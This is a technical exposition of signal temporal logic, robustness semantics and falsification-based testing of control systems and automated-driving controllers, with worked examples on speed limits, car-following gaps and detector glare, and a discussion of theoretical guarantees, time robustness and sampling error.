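# Signal temporal logic robustness as a search objective for finding failures in learned controllers and driving policies

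## Safety specifications, trajectories and the search for violations

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on measured quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed or its gap to the vehicle ahead. Engineers use it mostly to test control systems in simulation. Each simulated run produces a trajectory, which records the relevant quantities over time, and a monitoring program checks it against the requirement. The program can return a Boolean verdict, true or false, or a robustness value, which is a number that is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the number measures the margin.

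Because robustness is a graded number, an optimisation program can try an input, compute its robustness, and favour inputs that lower the value until one takes it below zero and the requirement fails. This search is called falsification, and an input or scenario that breaks the requirement is called a counterexample. Researchers developed the method on conventional control systems and have since applied it to neural networks and automated driving.

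### Closed loops and learned controllers

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front, is an example of a closed loop. The plant is the physical object under control, here the car with its engine and brakes. The controller reads measurements and computes commands. The environment is everything else that acts on the plant, such as the road, the weather and other drivers. The loop is closed because the commands change how the car moves, which changes the next measurements and therefore the next commands.

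An automated car has the same feedback loop with more stages. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes a perception system that uses camera, lidar and radar data to estimate where the ego vehicle (the one under test) is relative to other vehicles and pedestrians. A path planner turns that estimate into a short-term plan, and a tracking controller turns the plan into accelerator, brake and steering commands. A detector that misses a car in one camera frame may find it in the next, so an image that fools the detector in isolation need not cause a crash. Tuncali and colleagues therefore test the whole loop instead of the network alone.

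A learned controller is one whose behaviour comes from training and not from hand-written rules. In some driving systems a neural network only locates objects in images; in others it maps the image straight to actuator commands. Proving such a system safe would mean showing that every trajectory it can produce meets the requirement. The network itself makes this difficult. AlexNet, an image classifier that is small by current standards, has 60 million parameters, and its behaviour depends on 1.2 million training images, so characterising the network is in some ways as hard as characterising the data. Whether or not a system includes learned components, no algorithm can decide in general if all its trajectories satisfy an STL formula, even for simple classes of systems (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018). Their survey, *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, covers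 physical processes under the control of embedded computers. It calls complete formal verification of these systems "impossible, if not meaningless", because nobody has a practically exact model of the physical world in which the system will operate.

Verification tools can sometimes prove safety when known differential equations describe the plant and a feedforward network acts as the controller. A car that steers by camera through simulated traffic is far more complex, and the usual practice for such systems is to simulate many runs and check each one. The difficulty is choosing which runs to simulate, since checking a single trajectory is easy.

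### Writing a requirement in STL

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality on the quantities at one instant, such as "the speed is at most 120" or "the gap is more than 5 metres". Any such inequality can be written as $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ is the trajectory's value at time $t$ and $h$ is a function that maps it to a number. (Strict and non-strict inequalities differ only where $h$ is exactly 0.) For the speed limit, $h$ is 120 minus the speed.

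Formulas can be combined with "not", "and", "or" and "if ... then", as in ordinary logic, and with three time operators. "Always" requires a formula to hold at every moment of a stated window. "Eventually" requires it to hold at some moment of the window. "Until" requires one formula to hold up to some moment in the window at which a second formula holds. Each window is counted from the moment of evaluation, which makes nesting useful. Tuncali and colleagues give the example "whenever $y$ drops below −10, within 2 time units it should rise above 10", where each drop starts its own two-unit window.

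"Always" is written $\mathbf{G}$ (globally), "eventually" $\mathbf{F}$ (finally) and "until" $\mathbf{U}$, each with its time window as a subscript. The simplest formulas are the constant "true" and any predicate $\mu$. If $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ are formulas, so are $\neg\varphi_1$ ("not"), $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ ("and") and, with time bounds $a \le b$, $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ ("until"). The other operators are abbreviations of these. "Eventually $\varphi$" is "true until $\varphi$", "always $\varphi$" is "not eventually not $\varphi$", and "if $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" is "not $\varphi_1$, or $\varphi_2$".

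A requirement from circuit design shows how much fits on one line. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, want a signal $x$ to stay below 6 in absolute value at all times. In addition, whenever a trigger switches on, the signal must settle: within 600 time units its absolute value has to drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300. With an upward arrow for "switches on", that becomes

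$$\mathbf{G}\big(\lvert x\rvert < 6 \;\wedge\; (\uparrow\text{trigger} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,\,600]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,\,300]}\,(\lvert x\rvert < 1))\big).$$

The inner pair of operators means that $\lvert x\rvert$ stays below 1 for a stretch of 300 units that begins within the next 600 units.

The Boolean semantics fixes when a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ satisfies a formula at time $t$. It works from the inside out:

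- A predicate holds at $t$ when $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$.
- $\neg\varphi$ holds when $\varphi$ does not, and $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ holds when both parts do.
- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds when $\varphi$ holds at every time from $t+a$ to $t+b$.
- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ holds when $\varphi$ holds at one or more of those times.
- $\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ holds when there is a time $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$ at which $\varphi_2$ holds, and $\varphi_1$ holds at every time from $t$ to $t'$.

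A trajectory satisfies the formula if the formula holds at time 0. Authors differ on small points, such as whether $\varphi_1$ must still hold at the instant $\varphi_2$ becomes true. In practice, a simulation may also end before the formula's time window does. Under the convention of Bartocci and colleagues, an "eventually" requirement must then be met before the simulation ends, while an "always" requirement holds if nothing has violated it by that point. So a run that stops early can pass an "always" requirement that a longer run would fail.

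### From a verdict to a number

A Boolean verdict records whether a signal satisfies a requirement, but not by how much. Donzé and Maler observe in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that, for the requirement $x \le c$, it puts a value slightly above $c$ in the same class as one far above it, and a marginal pass in the same class as a comfortable one. The difference matters because simulators have numerical errors and models have guessed parameters.

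Their route from verdict to number is short. Write "true" as $+1$ and "false" as $-1$. Then "and" is the minimum of two values, "or" is the maximum, and "not" is a change of sign. "Always" is a long "and" over all the moments in the window, hence a minimum over time, and "eventually" is a maximum over time. Now change a single thing: at the bottom, where a predicate used to contribute only the sign of $h(\mathbf{x}(t))$, let it contribute $h(\mathbf{x}(t))$ itself. Every other rule stays as it was, and the result is the robustness value, $\rho$:

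$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu, \mathbf{x}, t) &= h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, \mathbf{x}, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi_1, \mathbf{x}, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t)\big) \\
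\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t') \\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, \mathbf{x}, t') \\
\rho(\varphi_1\,\mathbf{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, \mathbf{x}, t'),\, \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\varphi_1, \mathbf{x}, t'')\Big)
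\end{aligned}
$$

(In continuous time the papers write infimum and supremum; on a finite list of samples these are just the minimum and the maximum.)

The rule for "until" scores each moment $t'$ in the window as a candidate for the switch from $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_2$. A candidate's score is the smaller of the value of $\varphi_2$ at $t'$ and the lowest value of $\varphi_1$ from the current time up to $t'$. The robustness of the whole formula is the highest of these scores.

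A positive robustness value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it does not. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) leave a value of zero undecided, because the trajectory is then on the boundary between satisfaction and violation, and the distance alone does not determine which side the boundary belongs to. They also prove that when the value is not zero, every trajectory whose maximum distance from the original is less than the value's magnitude satisfies or violates the formula just as the original does.

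Two versions of the base rule, which assigns robustness to a single predicate, are in use, and they can give different values. Donzé and Maler use the value of the function $h$. Fainekos and Pappas, and later Tuncali and colleagues, use the distance from the current point to the edge of the region where the predicate holds, with a minus sign outside that region. The two agree for a speed limit. For the predicate $x_1 + 2x_2 - 2 \ge 0$ at the point $(2, 1)$, the function gives 2 and the straight-line distance is about 0.89. The function version also depends on how the inequality is written. Multiplying $h$ by ten leaves the requirement unchanged but makes the robustness value ten times larger. For quantities that are only true or false, Bartocci and colleagues assign plus or minus infinity, which gives no degree of satisfaction or violation.

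The time needed to compute the robustness value of a recorded trajectory grows in proportion to the number of samples, as it does for the Boolean verdict. In most applications, this computation takes little time compared with running the simulation.

### Two worked examples

A standard test case for falsification tools is a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission, which the yearly ARCH-COMP competition of verification tools includes among its benchmarks. (Simulink is a widely used program for modelling control systems.) The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, and the outputs are vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. One requirement on this model is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds:

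$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,\,20]}\,(\text{speed} \le 120).$$

The predicate contributes $120 - \text{speed}$ at each moment, and "always" takes the minimum over the window, so the robustness value is 120 minus the peak speed in the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares two runs without braking. In the first, the driver starts at full throttle and then eases off. The speed peaks at about 119.6 within the window, and the robustness value is about +0.42. In the second, the driver stays at full throttle. The speed reaches 120.2 at the 20-second mark, and the value is about −0.21. Only the second run is a counterexample. The first also exceeds 120, but shortly after the window closes, which the requirement permits.

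A run that peaked at 60 would score +60, but its Boolean verdict would be "true", the same as for the run that came within half a unit of a violation.

The second example uses invented numbers for one car following another. The gap between them must always stay above 5 metres, and each trajectory has five samples, one second apart. The lead car brakes gently in one run and hard in the other.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
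|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking: gap (m) | 12 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Gentle braking: gap minus 5 | 7 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Gentle braking: closing speed (m/s) | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | −0.6 | −3.4 |
| Hard braking: gap (m) | 12 | 8.8 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Hard braking: gap minus 5 | 7 | 3.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

"Always" takes the smallest margin in the row. Under gentle braking that is +0.7, at 3 seconds, and the requirement holds with 70 centimetres to spare. Under hard braking it is −0.4. The gap recovers to 6.2 metres a second later, but this makes no difference, because a minimum depends only on the worst moment. (Samples can flatter a run, too. If the closing speed changes steadily between 2 and 3 seconds, the gap under gentle braking really bottoms out near 5.64 metres, and the margin is 0.64.)

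The "eventually" operator takes the largest margin in its time window. Under gentle braking, "at some moment between 2 and 4 seconds the gap exceeds 10 metres" has margins of −3.5, −4.3 and −2.3, so the requirement fails by 2.3 metres. An example of "until" is "the gap stays above 5 metres until the follower has stopped closing in, within 4 seconds". At each sample, the operator takes the smaller of the margin for "stopped closing in" and the smallest gap margin so far, and the robustness value is the largest of these results. The margin for "stopped closing in" is minus the closing speed, which is negative at the first three samples, so the requirement cannot be met at any of them. At 3 seconds the two margins are 0.6 and 0.7, and the smaller is 0.6. At 4 seconds they are 3.4 and 0.7, and the smaller is 0.7, so the robustness value is +0.7. This calculation compares metres per second directly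 with metres, so its result depends on the units chosen by whoever writes the formula.

### Falsification as minimisation

Write $\mathcal{M}(x_0, u)$ for the trajectory that the simulator $\mathcal{M}$ produces from the initial condition $x_0$ under the input signal $u$. The falsification problem is to find an allowed pair $(x_0, u)$ whose trajectory violates $\varphi$, and the usual approach is to treat it as the minimisation

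$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\, \mathcal{M}(x_0, u),\, 0\big).$$

The search can stop at the first negative robustness value without finding the true minimum, because a small violation counts as much as a large one. In driving scenarios, the search usually covers more than initial positions and input signals. Tuncali and colleagues also include scene parameters that stay constant during each run, some continuous, like light intensity, and some discrete, like vehicle model.

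An input signal has a value at every instant, and no optimiser can search over all such functions of time. The standard remedy is to describe the signal by its values at a few evenly spaced times, called control points, and interpolate between them. For the transmission, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, spread over 50 seconds. A candidate input is then a list of ten numbers, and falsification is a search in a ten-dimensional box. In the eased-off run, the throttle values are 100, 100, 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the three brake values are zero. The throttle points are about 8.3 seconds apart, so the throttle starts to fall at around 16.7 seconds, just early enough to keep the speed under the limit.

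Tuncali and colleagues shrink a signal even further in a small example with two cars. The following car uses adaptive cruise control, and the search varies the behaviour of the car in front, whose input has 201 samples, each with an acceleration and a driving mode. The requirement is that the distance between the cars stays above zero from 5 time units onwards. One input leads to a collision, with a robustness value of −1.0841 from the worst moment, at time 5.2446. To shrink the signal, they fix the starting positions and the driving mode, and reduce the acceleration to a starting and a final value joined by a straight line. The robustness value then depends on two numbers and can be shown on a heat map, where every point with a value below zero is a counterexample.

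Control points limit which inputs the search can try. With brake points at 0, 25 and 50 seconds and interpolation in between, no candidate can contain a press and release of the brake within the first 20 seconds. If only a brief tap on the brake exposes a fault, this search will miss it however long it runs. More control points would allow the tap but add dimensions to the search. Some set-ups instead hold the input constant from one point to the next, so that it can jump.

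A search that finds no negative robustness value does not prove that the system meets its specification, but engineers can use the lowest value found to see where the system came closest to failing. Bartocci and colleagues describe a study of an automatic insulin controller for type-1 diabetes in which falsification found violations of three requirements but not of three others, which required the absence of prolonged low and high blood sugar. The model may satisfy those three, or it may violate them under conditions the search did not reach.

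Robustness is difficult to minimise. Its nested minima and maxima make the function non-smooth, and the simulator can add discontinuities and many local minima, so most tools use derivative-free optimisers. Its advantage over Boolean verdicts is that it can guide the search before any failure is found. Boolean verdicts are the same for every passing run, so they give an optimiser no reason to prefer a throttle setting that peaks at 119.6 over one that peaks at 60. Robustness values favour the first because its margin is smaller. Whether this preference helps find a failure depends on the system, because the definition of robustness does not guarantee that runs with small margins tend to lie near runs that fail.

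### Where the ideas came from

Amir Pnueli introduced temporal logic to computer science as a way to specify how programs should behave over time. His linear temporal logic describes the order of events in a sequence of discrete states, but not the time between them. Metric temporal logic and a restricted form of it, metric interval temporal logic, added time bounds. In 2004 Maler and Ničković added predicates on real-valued signals to create signal temporal logic (STL). They also gave a procedure for turning an STL formula into a program that checks whether a simulation record satisfies it and returns true or false.

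Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas defined robustness for sampled trajectories in metric temporal logic in 2006 and extended it to continuous time in 2009. Meanwhile, a group working on biochemical models proposed a measure based on how far the constants in a formula must change before a given trajectory satisfies it. In 2010, Donzé and Maler restated Fainekos and Pappas's robustness for STL and gave an efficient way to compute it. They also added a separate measure of how far events can shift earlier or later without changing whether the trajectory satisfies the formula.

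Tools followed quickly. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, 2011) presented a Matlab toolbox that searches Simulink models for trajectories of minimal robustness. Breach, another Matlab toolbox, comes from the group around Donzé and Maler, who both worked at the Verimag laboratory in Grenoble. Verimag lists STL monitoring and falsification by optimisation among Breach's uses. Tuncali and colleagues built Sim-ATAV, an add-on to S-TaLiRo for testing automated driving.

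## What theory proves about the robustness value

Two different numbers go by the name of robustness. One is the true distance from a trajectory to the nearest trajectory with the opposite verdict, which Fainekos and Pappas call the robustness degree. The other is the number a monitoring program gets from the minima and maxima of the recursive definition, which they call the robustness estimate. Falsification tools minimise the estimate, so its relation to the true distance determines what a robustness value of, say, +0.7 is worth. (The proofs are for metric temporal logic, but STL formulas have the same structure.)

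### The true distance and the computed estimate

The distance between two trajectories is the largest difference between them at any moment:

$$d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}') = \sup_{t}\, \lVert \mathbf{x}(t) - \mathbf{x}'(t) \rVert .$$

A trajectory that strays 3 metres from another for a tenth of a second is therefore as far from it as one that stays 3 metres away throughout. All trajectories closer than $\varepsilon$ to a given one form a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around it.

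The robustness degree $D$ of a trajectory that satisfies the formula $\varphi$ is its distance to the nearest trajectory that violates $\varphi$. If the trajectory violates $\varphi$, $D$ is minus its distance to the nearest trajectory that satisfies $\varphi$. Every trajectory in the tube of radius $|D|$ around the original therefore has the same verdict, and no wider tube has this property.

Computing $D$ requires a description of every trajectory that satisfies the formula. Fainekos and Pappas outline a way to get one for a finite list of samples. The method goes through every combination of predicates that could be true at each sample, keeps those that satisfy the formula, and measures the distance to the regions they define. Two predicates give 16 combinations over two samples and $4^{500}$, or about $10^{301}$, over 500 samples. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness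 of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, likewise describe the exact computation as intractable for most STL formulas.

The estimate $\rho$ is cheap, and the main theorem of Fainekos and Pappas is that it errs in only one direction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
0 \le \rho \le D &\quad \text{if the trajectory satisfies } \varphi, \\
D \le \rho \le 0 &\quad \text{if it violates } \varphi.
\end{aligned}
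$$

The estimate therefore never exceeds the degree in absolute value. This implies the neighbourhood theorem mentioned earlier. The tube of radius $|\rho|$ may be narrower than necessary, but it never contains a trajectory with the opposite verdict.

This is because "and" and "or" are violated in different ways. A trajectory violates "$\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$" if it violates either part, so the distance to the nearest violation is exactly the minimum of the two separate distances. To violate "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$", it must violate both parts at once. The nearest trajectory that does so can be further away than the nearest violation of either part alone, so the maximum of the two separate distances can underestimate the true distance. "Always" behaves like "and" in this respect, and "eventually" behaves like "or". If the trajectory already violates the formula, the roles of "and"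 and "or" are reversed, because satisfying an "and" means repairing every violated part.

Fainekos and Pappas give two small examples of the resulting slack. In both, the signal $x$ stays at 0 forever.

- The requirement is that at all times $x$ lies between −1 and 2, or between −2 and 1. Together the two intervals cover everything from −2 to 2, so $x$ would have to move by 2 to cause a violation. But 0 is only 1 away from the nearest edge of each interval, and the maximum of 1 and 1 is 1. The estimate is 1 and the true distance is 2.
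- The requirement is that at all times $x \ge 0$ or $x \le 0$. No trajectory can violate this, so the true distance is infinite. Both predicates contribute 0, however, and the estimate is 0.

The second example is a problem for falsification because an optimiser would rank the run as the closest possible pass, although there is no failure to find. In the first example, writing the condition as one predicate, "$x$ lies between −2 and 2", makes the estimate exact. Fainekos and Pappas identify four sources of slack: an "or" between predicates, an "or" between larger formulas, parts of the formula that are always true, and the maximum over time inside "until" (and hence inside "eventually").

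They also identify formulas for which the estimate equals the true distance. If a formula contains only "and" and "always", with any negation applied directly to predicates, this holds for every trajectory that satisfies it; if it contains only "or" and "eventually", this holds for every trajectory that violates it. The speed limit and the minimum gap are both "always" requirements, so the estimate for a passing run is its true distance from a violation. "Whenever the car ahead brakes, the ego vehicle slows within 2 seconds" is different because "if ... then" is a form of "or", so a small positive value may understate how far the run is from a violation.

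In Donzé and Maler's version of the neighbourhood theorem, which uses their own base rule, the guarantee applies to the values of the predicate functions, not to the raw measurements. In the car-following run with a margin of 0.7 metres, the verdict survives any change of less than 0.7 metres in the gap. But if the trajectory records the two cars' positions instead, an error of 0.4 metres in each position, towards the other car, closes the gap by 0.8 metres and breaks the requirement. Signed distances avoid this problem because, as Schön and Lindemann note, moving the measured point changes its signed distance by no more than the distance moved.

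### Sign agreement and the value zero

A positive robustness estimate means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative one means that it violates the formula. An estimate of zero doesn't determine which, because a satisfying trajectory is only guaranteed a value of at least zero and a violating one a value of at most zero.

At a speed of exactly 120, "at most 120" holds and "below 120" fails, but both have the value 0. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, regard this loss of the difference between strict and non-strict inequalities as inevitable in the framework. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats zero as inconclusive, while *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) counts it as satisfied. The second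 convention is convenient, but it can count both a formula and its negation as satisfied. At a speed of exactly 120, for example, "at most 120" and "not at most 120" both have the value 0.

A robustness value of exactly 0 is rare when the quantities are noisy and real-valued, but a simulator can produce one systematically. Suppose a simulator stops two cars at the moment of contact, so the recorded gap never falls below 0. The requirement "the gap stays above 0" then has robustness 0 in every crash, and a tool that counts only negative values as failures reports none of them. Requiring a gap above 0.1 metres solves the problem.

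### Three ways to miss a failure

When the robustness value is nonzero, its sign always agrees with the Boolean verdict. On a single recorded trajectory, the robustness check finds no failure that the pass-or-fail check misses. People say that robustness-guided testing "finds failures that pass-or-fail testing misses". This can be true, but only if "miss", which has at least three meanings, refers to something other than misjudging a trajectory.

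A test campaign can miss a failure even if the verdict on every simulated run is correct, because it may never have run the scenario that produces the failure. A graded objective can help here, since the values from passing runs may indicate where to look next. The theorems above do not guarantee this, because they relate trajectories to each other and not to inputs.

A campaign can also pass a run that came very close to failing. The robustness value shows this without any search. If the specification requires a gap of at least 5 metres, a run whose gap shrank to 5.1 metres passes with a margin of 0.1, and an engineer may want to look at it. A Boolean check with a stricter threshold, say 6 metres, would flag the same run, but someone would have to choose that threshold in advance. With the robustness value, an engineer can sort all the runs afterwards.

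Finally, the specification may not describe the failure. If the only requirement is a minimum gap to the car ahead, a run in which the ego vehicle keeps its distance but mounts the pavement passes with a good margin. The Boolean verdict and the robustness value come from the same formula, so neither reflects what the formula leaves out. A search that minimizes robustness can even move away from such runs if they have large margins on the quantities the formula mentions.

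### Nearby trajectories and nearby scenarios

The guaranteed tube contains trajectories, which are outputs of the simulation, but a tester chooses inputs, such as starting positions, the lead car's acceleration, and the weather. Applying the guarantee to inputs requires knowing how far the trajectory can move when the input changes a little. Fainekos and Pappas state that if nearby starting conditions keep the trajectory within $\delta$ of the original, and the robustness value is greater than $\delta$, then all those starting conditions are safe.

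If the trajectory moves by at most $L$ times the change in the input, a run with robustness $\rho > 0$ proves that every input within a distance of $\rho / L$ also satisfies the specification. For some systems, an engineer can derive a usable $L$ from the equations. Fainekos and Pappas cite earlier work with Antoine Girard that verified linear systems from simulations in this way. With a neural network in the loop, $L$ may be very large, or the trajectory may jump as the input changes, in which case no finite $L$ exists.

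In a constructed example, a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 100 metres away. It brakes at 8 m/s² once its vision system detects the obstacle, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The gap must stay above 5 metres. The only scenario parameter is the glare of a low sun, from 0 to 1. One detector loses range gradually: its range is 60 metres at a glare of 0.50 and falls by one metre for every further 0.01. The other is a learned detector whose range drops abruptly from 60 metres to 20 when the glare exceeds 0.70. The simulation ends at contact.

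| Glare | Gradual detector: range (m) | Robustness (m) | Abrupt detector: range (m) | Robustness (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60 | +30 | 60 | +30 |
| 0.60 | 50 | +20 | 60 | +30 |
| 0.70 | 40 | +10 | 60 | +30 |
| 0.71 | 39 | +9 | 20 | −5 |
| 0.82 | 28 | −2 | 20 | −5 |

With the abrupt detector, the car stops 35 metres short of the obstacle at a glare of 0.70, a margin of 30 metres. At 0.71 it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. The neighbourhood theorem still holds, because it covers only trajectories whose gap stays within 30 metres of the gap at 0.70. The small change in glare produces a trajectory outside that range, with a gap that differs by 35 metres at the moment of impact.

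For the gradual detector, $L$ is 100 metres per unit of glare. The single run at 0.50, with its margin of 30, therefore shows that the detector passes at every glare level from 0.50 up to but not including 0.80, where the robustness value reaches zero. The value also falls steadily towards the failure, so a search can follow the decrease. For the abrupt detector, the value is +30 right up to the jump, so a search that starts below 0.70 gets the same number everywhere and learns no more than it would from a series of passes. Donzé and Maler show how to compute the sensitivity of the robustness value to a system parameter, given a simulator that supplies the necessary derivatives, but that sensitivity is zero where the value is constant, so it would not guide the search either.

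How often real learned controllers behave like this has to be measured, but there is some evidence that small changes can have large effects. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested controllers that had learned by trial and error on simulated control tasks, including Dreamer V3 balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. After the experiment shifted a state by $10^{-4}$, the original and shifted trajectories converged again in some tasks but moved apart exponentially in others. Some of the diverging trajectories kept circling within a region of high reward, so divergence does not always mean failure. But any $L$ for such a controller grows quickly with the length of the simulation, so the range of inputs that one good run can clear shrinks as the simulation gets longer.

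### Margins in time

The results so far cover changes in a signal's values at fixed moments, but Donzé and Maler point out that they ignore changes in timing. They compare three signals under the requirement that $x$ becomes positive at some moment in a window. One is positive for most of the window, one spikes briefly, and one becomes positive just before the window ends. All three have the same robustness value because they reach the same maximum, but a slight delay would make the third violate the requirement.

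Akazaki and Hasuo give a more practical case, an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. If the model represents the airbag's state as a quantity that switches from −1 to 1 when it opens, an airbag that opens after 1 millisecond and one that opens after 9.99 milliseconds both have a robustness of 1.

Donzé and Maler's time robustness measures tolerance to shifts in timing. It has two versions, one for events that come late and one for events that come early. For a single predicate at time $t$, the delay version is the length of time for which the predicate has already had its present truth value, counted as positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. The early version instead uses the length of time after $t$ for which the predicate keeps that value. Both versions extend to larger formulas by the same minimum, maximum and sign-change rules as before.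 If the delay version gives $s > 0$, shifting events later by less than $s$ leaves the verdict unchanged.

For "the airbag operates within 10 milliseconds", the delay version measures how long the airbag has been open at the deadline, since that is the moment in the window when it has been open longest. The airbag that opened after 1 millisecond has been open for 9 milliseconds by then, and the one that opened after 9.99 milliseconds has been open for 0.01. These are exactly the delays that each can tolerate.

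Time robustness has a drawback as a search objective, which is that its value jumps whenever a predicate switches between true and false. Donzé and Maler call this unavoidable. The value also depends on what is allowed to shift in time. In *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, Rodionova and colleagues (2022) distinguish a synchronous version, in which everything shifts together, from an asynchronous one, in which the parts shift separately. They prove for both that a positive value implies satisfaction and a negative one implies violation. The distinction matters in traffic because a pedestrian can be late while the car is on time. In *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to logs of time-stamped events. In their example, a response must follow a request by 10 to 20 time units,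 so responses after 11, 17 and 15 units all pass, with margins of 1, 3 and 5. They also prove that the sign of the value agrees with satisfaction or violation, but here too a value of zero does not settle whether the specification holds.

A run may tolerate 2 metres of position error or 1 second of delay and still fail under both together, so separate margins in space and time do not give a joint guarantee. Donzé and Maler therefore ask, for each level of spatial margin, how much time shift the run can absorb. Schön and Lindemann define the whole set of best trade-offs between the two. They apply this to a recorded scene from the Waymo Open Dataset, in which a vehicle passes a crossing moments before a pedestrian steps into the road, with a required separation of 1 metre. The tolerable position error falls almost in a straight line as the allowed time shift grows. In another of their examples,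 the flight path of an F-16 jet, a climb that the jet must complete within a window limits the margin for small time shifts, and the deadline for leaving a danger zone limits it for shifts of 30 steps or more. An ordinary robustness value would show only the first of these limits. The Waymo calculation took 0.67 seconds, but one of the three requirements on the jet took 53 seconds for a single trajectory, which would be slow in a search over thousands of runs.

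### What happens between samples

A simulator records samples, but the requirement usually concerns continuous time. Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, warn that a continuous signal and its samples need not satisfy the same formula. When "always" is applied to a single predicate, sampling can miss a dip but cannot add one, so the sampled robustness is never lower than the true value. A violation in the samples is therefore a real violation of the continuous signal, but a pass may be false. For "eventually" applied to a single predicate, sampling can miss the peak, so the sampled robustness is never higher than the true value and a violation may be false.

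A window can even contain no samples. In an example from the 2009 paper, a signal lasts 2.4 time units, samples arrive every 0.5, and a predicate must hold throughout the window from 2.2 to 4.2. The last sample is at 2.0, so there is nothing in the window to check, and the formula is true whatever the signal does between 2.2 and 2.4.

The remedy of Fainekos and Pappas is to bound how far the signal can move during one sampling step. Call that bound $E$. If the samples are evenly spaced and fall on the edges of the formula's time windows, and the run is long enough for the formula, then

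$$\rho_{\text{sampled}} - E \;\le\; \rho_{\text{continuous}} \;\le\; \rho_{\text{sampled}} + E .$$

For "until", the sampled formula must also require the first condition to hold at the instant the second becomes true. A sampled value above $E$ then proves that the continuous signal satisfies the requirement, and one below $-E$ proves that it does not. A value between $-E$ and $E$ proves neither. In one example, a feedback system with a limited actuator must enter a narrow band around zero and stay there. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the sampled value is about 0.238 and $E$ is about 0.049, so the continuous value lies between roughly 0.189 and 0.286.

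In the car-following run, samples are one second apart and the gap changes by at most 3.4 metres per second, so $E$ is 3.4 metres. The sampled margin of 0.7 therefore proves nothing about the time between samples. With samples every 0.1 seconds, $E$ drops to 0.34 metres, the sampled margin is about 0.64, and the pass is certain. Finer sampling cannot always reduce $E$ to zero. In another example, the signal includes noise of up to 0.1 in either direction, so two readings can differ by 0.2 however close together they are.

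Donzé and Maler instead join the samples with straight lines and compute the robustness of the resulting signal. This handles unevenly spaced samples, which many simulators produce, but it assumes that the signal follows those lines between samples. In the car-following run, the line from 6.5 to 5.7 metres never goes below 5.7, so this method misses the true minimum of 5.64 metres, as the samples alone do.

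## How search algorithms use the robustness value

### Searching with only pass or fail

The simplest falsifier draws inputs uniformly at random, simulates each one and stops at the first violation. If a fraction $p$ of the allowed inputs violates the specification, each draw misses with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent draws find a counterexample with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N .$$

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of $N = 1500$ simulations for a competition trial. If $p = 0.0001$, the chance of success within that limit is about 14%, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 simulations. The formula assumes nothing about the system other than the value of $p$, so it holds for both a thermostat and a car that steers by camera.

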